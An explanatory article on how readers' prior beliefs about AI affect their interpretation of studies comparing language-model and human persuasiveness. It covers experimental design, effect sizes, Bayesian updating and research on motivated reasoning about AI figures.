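# How prior beliefs about language models shape the reading of studies of their persuasiveness

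## What persuasion studies measure and where prior beliefs can enter

Studies of AI persuasion are experiments that measure how much text from a language model changes what people think or do, often compared with text that humans wrote for the same purpose. A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

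Researchers have had models argue for carbon taxes and vaccination, talk people out of conspiracy theories and raise money for charities. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of this work by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. This excludes cases where a chatbot happens to shift a user's politics while answering a question about tax law.

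A prior belief, or prior, is what someone believes, and how confidently, before seeing a given piece of evidence. Nearly everyone who takes part in, designs or reads a persuasion study has priors about AI chatbots. The influence of these priors has become a more pressing issue since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversation. Tadepalli (2026), however, argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that success in experiments has not turned into persuasion outside them.

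### A typical experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical design to study political attitudes. On a website, a participant (the persuadee) reads one of ten policy stances on British politics and answers three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The mean of the three answers is the starting attitude. Software then randomly assigns the persuadee a chat partner, which may be a human or an AI trying to win agreement with the stance, or an AI that chats about a neutral, non-political topic. The two alternate messages for two to ten turns (the median conversation with a persuader took six turns and 14 minutes). Afterwards the persuadee answers the same three questions again.

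Random assignment makes the groups comparable. People who distrust chatbots, people who know a lot about the policy and people who change their minds easily should be about equally common in every group, so a later difference between groups must come from the conversations or from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues had the human persuaders logged on at the same time as the models, so that both got their partners from the same stream of arriving participants.

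The non-political chat is an active control, a condition in which people do something similar to the treatment but without the ingredient under study. A control is needed because people's ratings move even when nobody argues with them. They may read the question more carefully the second time, or click a slightly different point on the scale. Some researchers use a control group that receives no message at all. In an experiment on propaganda by Goldstein and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues describe, about 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with a thesis, against 43.5% of those who had read an article by the early model GPT-3 and about 47% of those who had read a human-written original. An active control also subtracts any effect of sitting in a chat window for a while. It accounts less well for people's wish to please the researchers, because only those who have just heard a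 quarter of an hour of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researchers hope for.

The persuasive effect is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, measured against the control group. Researchers usually give it in percentage points (pp). On the 0 to 100 scale, one point is one unit. When the outcome is a share of people, as in the propaganda experiment, one point is the difference between, say, 40% and 41%.

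Hackenburg and colleagues also ran their experiments single-blind, meaning that they did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. They did not ask persuadees to guess, either, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have influenced the later ones. Persuadees could still infer that their partner was an AI when long, polished replies arrived almost at once.

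### An example in numbers

Suppose that 1,500 people take part in such an experiment, 500 in each group. The figures are invented.

| Group | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active control | 50 | 51 | – |
| Human persuader | 50 | 57 | 6 pp |
| AI persuader | 50 | 61 | 10 pp |

The control group drifted up by one point. Subtracting this from the human persuaders' seven-point gain and the AI's eleven-point gain leaves effects of 6 and 10 pp. The AI's 4 pp advantage does not depend on the control group, because the same amount comes off both gains, but the ratio of the effects does. If the control group had ended at 53, the effects would have been 4 and 8 pp, and a newspaper could have reported that AI was twice as persuasive as people instead of 1.7 times, even with the same answers from everyone who talked to a persuader.

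An effect of ten points is realistic. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports an average of about that size from a British study in which more than 42,000 people talked about politics with 19 different models. Simon compares the effect to a customer who enters a bar mildly against beer and, after talking with the barman, feels lukewarm about it but still prefers wine. The average could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move.

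Even with perfect random assignment, one group may by luck contain more people who were about to change their minds. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true value. If individual ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points (a measure of how widely they scatter around the mean), the interval around the 4 pp advantage runs from about 0.9 to 7.1. The interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the AI's lead, but the true lead could well be trivial or nearly twice the 4 pp estimate. With 100 people in each group instead of 500, the interval would run from about −3 to 11, so the same 4 pp result would be consistent with anything from a small disadvantage for the AI to an 11 pp advantage.

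In practice, researchers get more precise estimates than this simple comparison gives. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a statistical model that compares persuadees who started with the same attitude on the same issue. It also accounts for the fact that the conversations were not independent, because the same persuader held many of them and the same persuadee often took part in several.

Percentage points are easy to grasp, but not every study has a 0 to 100 scale. Some use five-point scales and others count how many people complied with a request. To combine such results, researchers convert them into a standardised effect size, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. A common one is Hedges' g:

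g = J × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

where J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9) and N is the number of people in the two groups together. The fraction without J is known as Cohen's d, and it runs slightly too high in small samples; J corrects for that. In the example, the AI's advantage over the humans is 4 / 25, or 0.16, and J is so close to 1 that it makes no visible difference. With ten people per group J would be about 0.96. The conversion has a cost. If opinions on some other issue scattered only half as widely, the same shift of 4 pp would give a g of 0.32, so two studies can report different values of g for the same movement on the scale.

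Readers also need to know which two groups g compares. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) compared AI with humans. They pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a g of 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This means that models and people were about equally persuasive on average, not that models failed to persuade. The estimates also varied considerably, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of that variation to real differences between studies and the rest to sampling chance.

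### Rated and measured persuasiveness

Many studies measure a text's rated persuasiveness instead of attitude change. Researchers show people a text and ask how convincing, effective or well argued it is. These ratings are judgements about the message and may be weak evidence of its effect on the people who gave them. Noels and colleagues class such ratings, along with trust in the source, as proxies, and distinguish them from direct outcomes such as changed beliefs, intentions and actions. In one study they describe, participants rated vaccination messages from GPT-3 above official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is evidence that the GPT-3 messages read well, but not that they made any participant more willing to get vaccinated.

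The two kinds of measure are easy to mix up, even in careful work. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings may overstate persuasion, and when a study had more than one outcome, they used the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. But only ratings were available for the vaccination messages, so two of their twelve estimates are ratings, which they coded as attitude.

How much the distinction matters depends on how closely ratings track real change. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results from before the era of language models and found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. The link is substantial, and they took it as support for using ratings to test campaign material, but it leaves more than four fifths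 of the variation in attitude unexplained. A correlation across people also shows only that those who rate a message highly tend to agree with its conclusion, perhaps because they agreed beforehand. It does not show that the message with the higher average rating changes more minds, which a comparison between AI and human texts needs to establish.

Beliefs about AI may also affect ratings of a text differently from changes in opinion. A person who dislikes the idea of machine-written argument can give a text a lower rating for that reason and still change their opinion on the issue. Böhm and colleagues found something similar in an experiment reported by Noels and colleagues. When participants learned that an AI had written a piece of advice, they rated its author as less competent but were just as willing to follow the advice. Willingness is a stated intention, so the result is only suggestive.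 A reader could also admire the fluency of a model's essay and give it top marks without changing their opinion.

### Whose beliefs, and at which step

Participants' prior beliefs affect the results from the first rating onwards. Some of these beliefs concern the issue itself. A participant who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise only ten points, however good the argument. Others concern AI. During the conversation, participants who suspect that their partner is a machine may trust its claims more or less than they otherwise would. At the second rating, participants may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their mind.

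Random assignment does not remove the influence of participants' prior beliefs about AI. It places about as many sceptics in the human group as in the AI group, but only those in the AI group have an AI to react to, so their reaction becomes part of the AI's measured effect. This is a flaw if researchers want to know how well a model argues, and they should try to remove the reaction, usually by single-blinding. But if the study is meant to show what an openly labelled campaign chatbot would achieve, the public's feelings about chatbots are part of the effect it should measure.

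Researchers' beliefs can affect how they design a study. They have to choose the human comparator (the people whose persuasive effect is compared with the model's) and decide what to pay them, how long to let them prepare, what instructions to give the model and what rules to impose on the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted their models with a strategy that earlier research had found to be the most effective. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from borrowing text from an AI, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. Both decisions were reasonable, but a researcher who expected humans to win might have decided otherwise. Preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, stops researchers from changing the analysis to suit their hopes, but it does not remove expectations that are already in the plan.

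Anyone who summarises a field has to make similar decisions. Hölbling and colleagues screened 112 records and assessed 49 papers in full. They excluded 38 of these for methodological reasons and four for missing data, which left seven studies. The first author did the screening and consulted the second in doubtful cases. Noels and colleagues sorted studies by whether models persuaded better than humans, equally well or worse. They marked a study as showing superhuman persuasion if at least one of its systems beat the human comparator, but they left the column for inferior persuasion empty, explaining that no study had found humans ahead under every design it tried. Because the standard for inferior persuasion is stricter, a reader who only glances at the table could easily think the experiments favour models more strongly than they do.

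Readers' prior beliefs enter last, after the results are fixed, when readers decide whether to trust a study, which situations it applies to and how much weight to give it against their other beliefs. Most readers don't state these judgments, but Linch (2026) does in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch accepts that models outperformed expert humans in the experiments, but gives more weight to a general impression that AI persuasion has achieved little in the real world, and on balance places current models somewhere between the median person and the median professional. A reader who trusts controlled experiments more than general impressions could accept every result Linch cites and still rank the same models higher.

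## When a prior belief is a reasonable guide and when it is a bias

A reader who fully believed every new result, whatever they already knew, would have to change their mind each time two studies disagreed. Some reliance on prior beliefs is therefore reasonable, though someone who trusts controlled experiments might call Linch's reliance on a general impression biased. It is harder to say how much a prior belief should count. In simple cases this can be calculated with probability theory, and the calculation shows that some behaviour that looks prejudiced is correct.

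### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, connects a prior with what someone should believe after seeing new evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

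Two readers can both update correctly on the same study and still disagree, because they started with different priors. Suppose that a sound study would report "AI wins" with probability 0.9 if language models have a real persuasive advantage over people, and with probability 0.05 if they do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. After an "AI wins" result, a reader who had given the advantage a 10% chance should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. A reader who started at 80% should now be almost 99% sure.

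Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that the likelihood ratio alone determines the direction in which a belief moves. Two people who agree on how probable the result was under each hypothesis must therefore move in the same direction, however far apart they start.

A prior belief is a reasonable guide to the extent that it summarises earlier evidence. Someone who expected little difference in persuasiveness between models and people could point to the pooled effect near zero that Hölbling and colleagues found, although newer models may well do better than the ones in those studies. Another person might have expected the same result because they dislike the idea of a machine out-arguing them. Bayes' rule takes either prior as given and updates it in the same way.

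### Combining a prior with an estimate

Persuasion studies usually report a quantity instead of a verdict. Suppose that a reader's prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that a study reports an estimate x with standard error e, which measures how far chance alone is likely to throw the estimate off. The reader's updated belief is another bell curve, with

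posterior mean = (m / s² + x / e²) / (1 / s² + 1 / e²)

Statisticians call 1 / s² and 1 / e² precisions. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, so a confident prior has more influence on it than a vague one.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate their models' advantage over elite debaters at 4.6 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.77 and a precision (one divided by the standard error squared) of about 1.69. A sceptic whose prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a prior precision of 1, so the sceptic should give the estimate 1.69 / 2.69, or 63%, of the weight and end at 2.9 pp. An enthusiast whose prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 has a prior precision of only 0.11 and should end at 4.6 pp. The gap between them should shrink from 5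 pp to less than 2 pp.

The sceptic's estimate is low more because of confidence than pessimism. A doubter with the same prior mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 3 would end at 4.3 pp. The sceptic's standard deviation of 1 means being about 95% sure that the true advantage lies between −2 and 2 pp, which is hard to justify when earlier studies differed as much as Hölbling and colleagues found.

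The standard error covers only chance, not errors from the design, such as a chat format that suits models better than people. Suppose the sceptic thinks the design could have pushed the result up or down, with a standard deviation of 4 pp. The variances add, so e² rises from about 0.6 to 16.6, the weight on the study's estimate falls below 6%, and the sceptic's final estimate is 0.3 pp.

| Reader | Prior mean (SD) | Posterior mean, chance error only | Posterior mean, with design bias |
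|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0 (1) | 2.9 pp | 0.3 pp |
| Enthusiast | 5 (3) | 4.6 pp | 4.9 pp |

With the allowance for design bias, the readers end almost as far apart as they began. Even with infinitely many participants, the sceptic would still end at about 0.3 pp, because a larger sample does not reduce the doubt about the design. The sceptic would need about 17 such studies, with unrelated flaws, before the evidence weighed as much as the prior. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the 4 pp allowance, and a reader who uses it should be able to say what could cause an error almost as large as the reported effect.

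If the sceptic who ends at 2.9 pp really held that prior and had no doubts about the design, they would have expected an estimate of 4.6 pp or more only about once in 7,500 tries. A result that unlikely is a reason to ask whether the study went wrong or the prior was too narrow. The formula above can't account for this because it fixes the weight of the estimate before anyone sees the result.

### Judging a study by its result

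A reader who can't fully check a study's methods can look at its findings before judging the methods and still be fair.

In this example, the numbers for a sound study are the same as before, and an unsound study finds that AI wins half the time, whether or not AI has a real advantage. Before seeing the result, two readers both think the study has a 70% chance of being sound. One thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has a real advantage, and the other thinks there is an 80% chance. The study then finds that AI wins.

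Of 1,000 such studies, the more sceptical reader expects 700 to be sound and 300 to be unsound. The sound ones should produce about 95 AI wins, because the reader thinks that a real advantage is unlikely and false alarms are rare. The unsound ones should produce 150, so only about 39% of the 245 wins come from sound studies. The advantage is real in about 78 of the 245, so the reader's belief in it should rise from 10% to 32%. The table gives the same calculation for the other reader, and for when the study reports that AI does not win.

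| | Reader who starts at 10% | Reader who starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| After "AI wins": belief in the advantage | 32% | 94% |
| After "AI wins": chance that the study is sound | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| After "AI does not win": belief in the advantage | 3% | 52% |
| After "AI does not win": chance that the study is sound | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Two readers with different beliefs about language models can each think better of a study when its result agrees with what they already believed, without either being biased. An unexpected result is more likely than an expected one to have come from a faulty study, just as an unexpected temperature reading is more likely to have come from a faulty thermometer.

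But a sceptic who dismissed the study and stayed at 10% would be wrong. The sceptic should think the study is probably flawed and still become three times as confident in its conclusion. The result should also affect a reader's judgement of the study's soundness less when the reader knows more about the methods. If preregistration and open data raised the prior chance of soundness from 0.7 to 0.95, a result of "AI wins" would lower it only to 0.84, and the sceptic's confidence in the conclusion would rise to 57%.

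### Experiments on congenial evidence

Psychologists have long known that people judge evidence by its conclusion. In the most famous experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one that found that the death penalty deters murder and one that found no deterrent effect. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then read about the methods, critics' objections and the replies to them. They rated the study's quality on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original design and results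 in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

| Mean quality rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues used the term "biased assimilation" for people's tendency to judge evidence that agrees with their view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it. They also reported attitude polarisation. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

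When students had seen only the result card, both groups reported moving in the direction of the result. The split appeared after they read the details and criticisms, when opponents of the death penalty who had read the pro-deterrence study reported a shift of 0.9 points against it. More information about methods seems to have given them more to object to.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got very similar ratings. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents 2.8 points higher. The participants again said that their views had become more extreme. Guess and Coppock argue that the original design could not show polarisation, because everyone read the same mix of evidence and there was no control group. In their larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against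 deterrence. Both supporters and opponents changed their views in the direction of the evidence they received. Among people with moderate views, each pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about the same amount.

Other work also suggests that biased assimilation is common and polarisation is not, so a person can rate a study poorly and still learn from it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, but the polarisation they found on capital punishment was in people's own reports of how much their attitudes had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, say that genuine polarisation occurs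 but is infrequent, and that some apparent cases are people who had no opinion and formed a moderate one.

Scientists also judge research reports to be better when the reports agree with their beliefs. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found this in a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and in a survey of practising scientists. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. The blogger ersby (2013) describes the survey in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics about the paranormal, and roughly 74 and 39 replied. They rated a made-up report of a telepathy experiment, which had good or bad methods and a positive or negative result. Both groups gave better ratings when the result agreed with their beliefs. The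 tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but with so few replies the difference could easily be chance (p < 0.10). In written comments, respondents did not make significantly fewer criticisms of the studies with good methods than of those with bad methods.

This can happen even when people don't feel strongly. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before they read about it. Those who predicted correctly rated the methods more highly and found the result more important and interesting.

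### Bias or correct reasoning?

All of this, including Koehler's finding about strong beliefs, is roughly what we would expect from the calculation in the previous table. A reader who starts at 50% should give the study a 0.69 chance of being sound if AI wins and 0.71 if it does not, whereas the reader who starts at 10% should give it 0.39 if AI wins and 0.80 if it does not.

Lord and colleagues accepted that people may fairly think less of a study that contradicts a well-founded expectation, and gave reports of herbal cures for cancer as an example. But they objected, in a passage that Jern and colleagues quote, that students then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it.

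Jern and colleagues showed that two people with opposing beliefs can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In one example, Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime, while Bob thinks it 80% likely that it doesn't. Each also thinks it 80% likely that most experts disagree with them. Both assume that a study reaches the true conclusion 90% of the time if the experts are right, but that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes either result equally likely. They then see two studies with opposite results. Such a conflict is less likely if the experts are right, so it is evidence that the experts are wrong. Since Alice and Bob each believe that the experts are on the other side, each should become more confident. By Bayes' rule, Alice's belief that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

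Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that the Stanford students thought like this. They tested the general idea on 417 people with a subject that nobody had feelings about. Participants learned that a patient had one of four fictional diseases, which belonged to two classes, and saw how common each disease was. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to a very rare disease in the other class. The correct response was to dismiss the second test as an error and become more certain of the likelier class. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of participants in this condition became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class. Without that question, participants most often became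 less certain, but the share who became more certain was still higher than in the control condition.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 US adults and found a similar pattern: 45% became more certain, compared with 31% in the control condition. But the average change in certainty was about the same in both conditions, and people polarised less than they should have.

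Bayes' rule can't justify every kind of polarisation. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst objects that many rational accounts overlook how predictable polarisation is. On the standard view, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The reader who starts at 10% in the table above has a 24% chance of ending at 32% and a 76% chance of ending at 3%, which averages to about 10%. Anyone who can foresee that the next ten studies will make them more confident should already be more confident. A reader of AI research who expects to grow more confident whatever the studies find therefore breaks this principle. Alice doesn't, because before the studies appeared she had to allow for the chance that both would go against her. Dorst does not conclude that people who polarise predictably are irrational, but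 argues in *Rational Polarization* that defending them means giving up standard Bayesian assumptions.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe motivated reasoning as reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion outweighs the wish to be accurate. They list how to identify it among the field's open questions. Ratings of a study aren't enough to identify it, because a person who hopes that AI will fail and a person with good grounds to expect it to fail may mark down the same study by the same amount.

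*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes two ways around the problem. One is to give people information for which there is a correct response. In an experiment by Thaler that the paper cites, participants first gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than the guess, and judged whether the message was true. Because they thought both directions equally likely, the message's direction gave them no reason to believe or doubt it. They still tended to trust messages that supported what they wanted to believe.

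The other method, which Little and Nunnari used, varies the order in which people receive information. Likelihood ratios multiply, so the order should not affect what people believe once they have all the same information. But people who first learn something that gives them a reason to want a conclusion may pay less attention to later facts against it. In a study with 1,500 Americans, Little and Nunnari varied whether people learned which party backed a ballot proposal before or after reading a reason for or against it. The order made no detectable difference. Yet the same participants showed the usual signs of bias, and rated reasons that matched their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale.

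In a second study, Little and Nunnari assigned people at random to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal ended up about 7 points more inclined to vote for it than those arguing against it. When they learned their side beforehand, the gap was almost 12 points. Wanting to win the argument seems to have changed how they read the information. The same may happen when people who have publicly argued that chatbots are dangerously persuasive, or that they are harmless, read a new study, but the experiment did not test that.

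A result of this kind can't completely rule out bias. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that if people's wishes shape only their priors, and they then treat new evidence correctly, hardly any experiment could detect the influence of those wishes. Williams (2025), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, defends the idea that party loyalty biases political thinking, but agrees that the common replies to critics of that idea fail.

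### Signs of bias

One mistake that no prior can justify is counting the prior twice. The reader who started at 10% used that prior to lower their estimate of the chance that the study was sound from 0.7 to 0.39. If they now treat 0.39 as independent information about the study and update from 10% again, the prior lowers their conclusion a second time, to 18% instead of the correct 32%.

It is worse to discard a study after deciding that it is probably unsound. Suppose two independent studies appear, and AI wins in only one of them. If readers handle them correctly, the studies nearly cancel out, and the reader at 10% goes to 11% and the reader at 80% to 82%. If each reader instead discards the study that contradicts their prior belief, the first goes to 3% and the second to 94%. Jern and colleagues likewise warn that people become overconfident if they discard the less likely result completely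 instead of leaving some chance that it was accurate.

Another sign is applying a standard to only one side. The sceptic can reasonably allow for a design bias of 4 pp, but should make the same allowance for a study with the same design in which humans win. If one study finds AI ahead by 4.6 pp and another, equally precise, finds humans ahead by 4.6 pp, a sceptic with a prior mean of 0 should stay at 0, whether they make the allowance for both studies or for neither. If they make it only for the study that favours AI, they will conclude that humans are ahead by 2.7 pp.

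*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) found in four studies that people were also more willing to count an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion as evidence when it supported what they wanted to believe. Jettinghoff sees this as a problem for the Bayesian defence, which mostly explains why people are hard on evidence they dislike. The defence may explain some of this leniency too, because an expected claim can make its source look somewhat more reliable, as the rise from 0.7 to 0.77 in the earlier example showed. But whether a single anecdote counts as evidence at all should not depend on which side it supports.

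The clearest sign of bias is a pattern of arithmetic errors that favour the answer a person wanted. Little and Nunnari cite experiments by Exley and Kessler in which people made basic addition errors when the wrong total led to a more pleasant belief. A prior can justify suspecting that a number was misreported, but it can't change what the reported numbers add up to. One wrong sum may be an accident, but accidental errors should favour each side about equally. When the errors mostly favour the preferred answer, they are hard to explain by anything other than that preference. Researchers can look for the same pattern when people work with figures that compare AI with humans.

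## How attitudes to AI distort the reading of human-versus-AI figures

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, looked for such errors by showing Germans small tables of results and asking which of two procedures had done better. Every table had one correct answer, which a reader could find by simple division. One version gave the results of an invented survey of people who had applied for a resident's parking permit:

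| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants saw only the counts and had to work out the last column themselves. That column shows that the AI did better. The clerks have more satisfied applicants only because they handled more applications, but a hurried reader may compare only 348 with 202. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* describes this as a common error in a similar puzzle about gun control and crime. A reader who compares only the dissatisfied applicants, 98 and 41, also ignores the totals but happens to reach the right answer. Someone who wants a particular side to win can therefore find a pair of numbers that seems to prove it did.

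### How the experiment worked

Each participant saw one of four versions of the table, chosen at random. In the version above, the AI had the better figures. In another, Hemesath and Tepe swapped the figures so that the clerks had the better ones. The remaining two versions had the same numbers, one in each arrangement, but the rows were labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". With these neutral labels, the arithmetic was just as hard, but feelings about AI could not affect how participants read the table.

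Before seeing the table, participants completed the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, a questionnaire by the psychologists Schepman and Rodway. The positive items cover the usefulness of AI and feelings such as excitement, while the negative ones cover worries about errors and unethical use, as well as feelings such as finding AI sinister. Participants also said how strongly they agreed that the government should regulate AI more strictly.

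A congenial result is one that agrees with the reader's existing attitude. Hemesath and Tepe scored congeniality from 0 to 1. When the AI had the better figures, they used the participant's score on the positive half of the attitude scale, and when the humans did, they used the score on the negative half. They then estimated how the chance of a right answer changed with congeniality, for real and for neutral labels, adjusting for education, age and gender. The neutral labels, which presented the rows as two municipalities, matter because enthusiasts for AI might simply be better at percentages. If so, they would also do better with these labels.

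Hemesath and Tepe preregistered both experiments and recruited adults from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. The first experiment had 1,692 participants and used the parking tables. The second had 2,464 and used tables on car safety and reoffending. The safety tables covered test drives of self-driving and conventional cars, with and without a dangerous technical failure. The reoffending tables covered forecasts by psychiatric experts or an AI program of whether prisoners would commit further crimes after release. They also tested a table on tumour detection but dropped it because they had mixed up labels and values in two versions.

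### What attitudes changed

| Subject | Attitudes to AI | Wish for stricter regulation | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | About 20 pp better with very congenial results, over 20 pp worse with very uncongenial ones | No clear effect | 52% |
| Self-driving cars | Similarly strong | Slight and doubtful | 66% |
| Recidivism | Worse with uncongenial results, no clear gain from congenial ones | Up to 15 pp worse with uncongenial results | 61% |

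The effects in the table are differences from the groups with neutral labels. The largest apply only to people at the ends of the scale of attitudes to AI. Under neutral labels, these attitudes made no difference to accuracy.

The parking question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. If the neutral-label groups scored near the overall average of 52%, people who saw the least congenial results were right only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Difficulty with the sum can't explain this, because the sum was equally hard for people who saw neutral labels.

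Views on regulation had a weaker and less regular effect, perhaps partly because of how Hemesath and Tepe measured them. Answers to their statements about regulation were barely consistent with one another (an alpha coefficient of 0.34, where 1 is perfect consistency, against 0.94 and 0.88 for the two halves of the attitude scale), so they used only the statement about stricter government regulation. The effects were considerably stronger when they repeated the analysis with a statement that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves. Wanting stricter regulation also differs from having a negative attitude to AI, since the correlation between the two was only 0.31.

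### Misreading or disbelief?

A wrong answer in this experiment doesn't always mean that the participant misread the table. For the cars, participants had to choose between saying that conventional cars are more reliable and saying that self-driving cars are. Both are claims about cars in general, and a participant may have reasons from outside the table for believing one of them.

In one version of Hemesath and Tepe's table, self-driving cars had no dangerous failure in 84% of 128 test drives, compared with 75% of 298 for conventional cars. The self-driving cars' lead was 8.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.1. Suppose a participant had expected conventional cars to lead by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4. Combining that expectation with the table's result by Bayes' rule gives conventional cars a lead of about 1 point. This participant could have read the table perfectly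 and changed their estimate by 9 points, yet still ticked the answer that Hemesath and Tepe counted as wrong.

The same defence works less well for parking permits. The possible answers concerned only which service had the better ratings, and a prior can't change that, even though the AI's 5-point lead is small enough to be chance (the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11) and wouldn't tell a trained reader much about AI in general. Attitudes affected these answers just as strongly, so honest doubt about the evidence can't account for all the errors. Some participants may have skipped the sum and given their opinion of AI instead, which would produce the same pattern. Hemesath and Tepe accept that giving less weight to contradictory data is less irrational if people treat the data as an uncertain signal. They suggest testing this by varying who supposedly produced the figures.

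The experiment also can't separate what people hoped from what they expected. Hemesath and Tepe randomised the tables but could only measure attitudes, using a scale that mixes feelings about AI with beliefs about how well it works. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to separate the two in a similar experiment on American politics, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They gave 2,355 people a table on one of five disputed topics, such as gun control or taxation. Participants were 9.3 pp more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their political side, and still 8.1 pp more likely after the researchers adjusted for what each person already believed about the topic. Agreement with prior beliefs added a separate 6 pp. If the same holds for AI, both liking AI and expecting it to do well would affect how people read a table, but nobody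 seems to have separated the two effects for AI.

Not every experiment of this kind finds an effect. Maguire and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 Americans tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans interpreted the tables about equally well, whichever conclusion the figures supported. Strong public disagreement about a subject is evidently not enough to make people misread figures about it.

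### Would better readers do better?

So few of Hemesath and Tepe's participants answered correctly that many were probably guessing or relying on a first impression, and attitudes could strongly affect such answers. Readers of a published study usually have an easier task because it already gives the percentages. *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), reported that people's conclusions from figures on politically divisive topics leaned towards their ideology, but much less so when the researchers simplified the problem.

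Being good with numbers seems to make people more accurate without making them less biased. Stagnaro and colleagues found that more numerate participants gave more right answers whether or not the answer suited them, but the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was about the same at every level of skill. They found no sign that numerate people are more biased, as an influential theory holds, because they can use their skill to defend their side. In the German experiments, better-educated people also gave more right answers, but Hemesath and Tepe found no substantial difference in the effect of attitudes between levels of education, although their samples were small for such a comparison.

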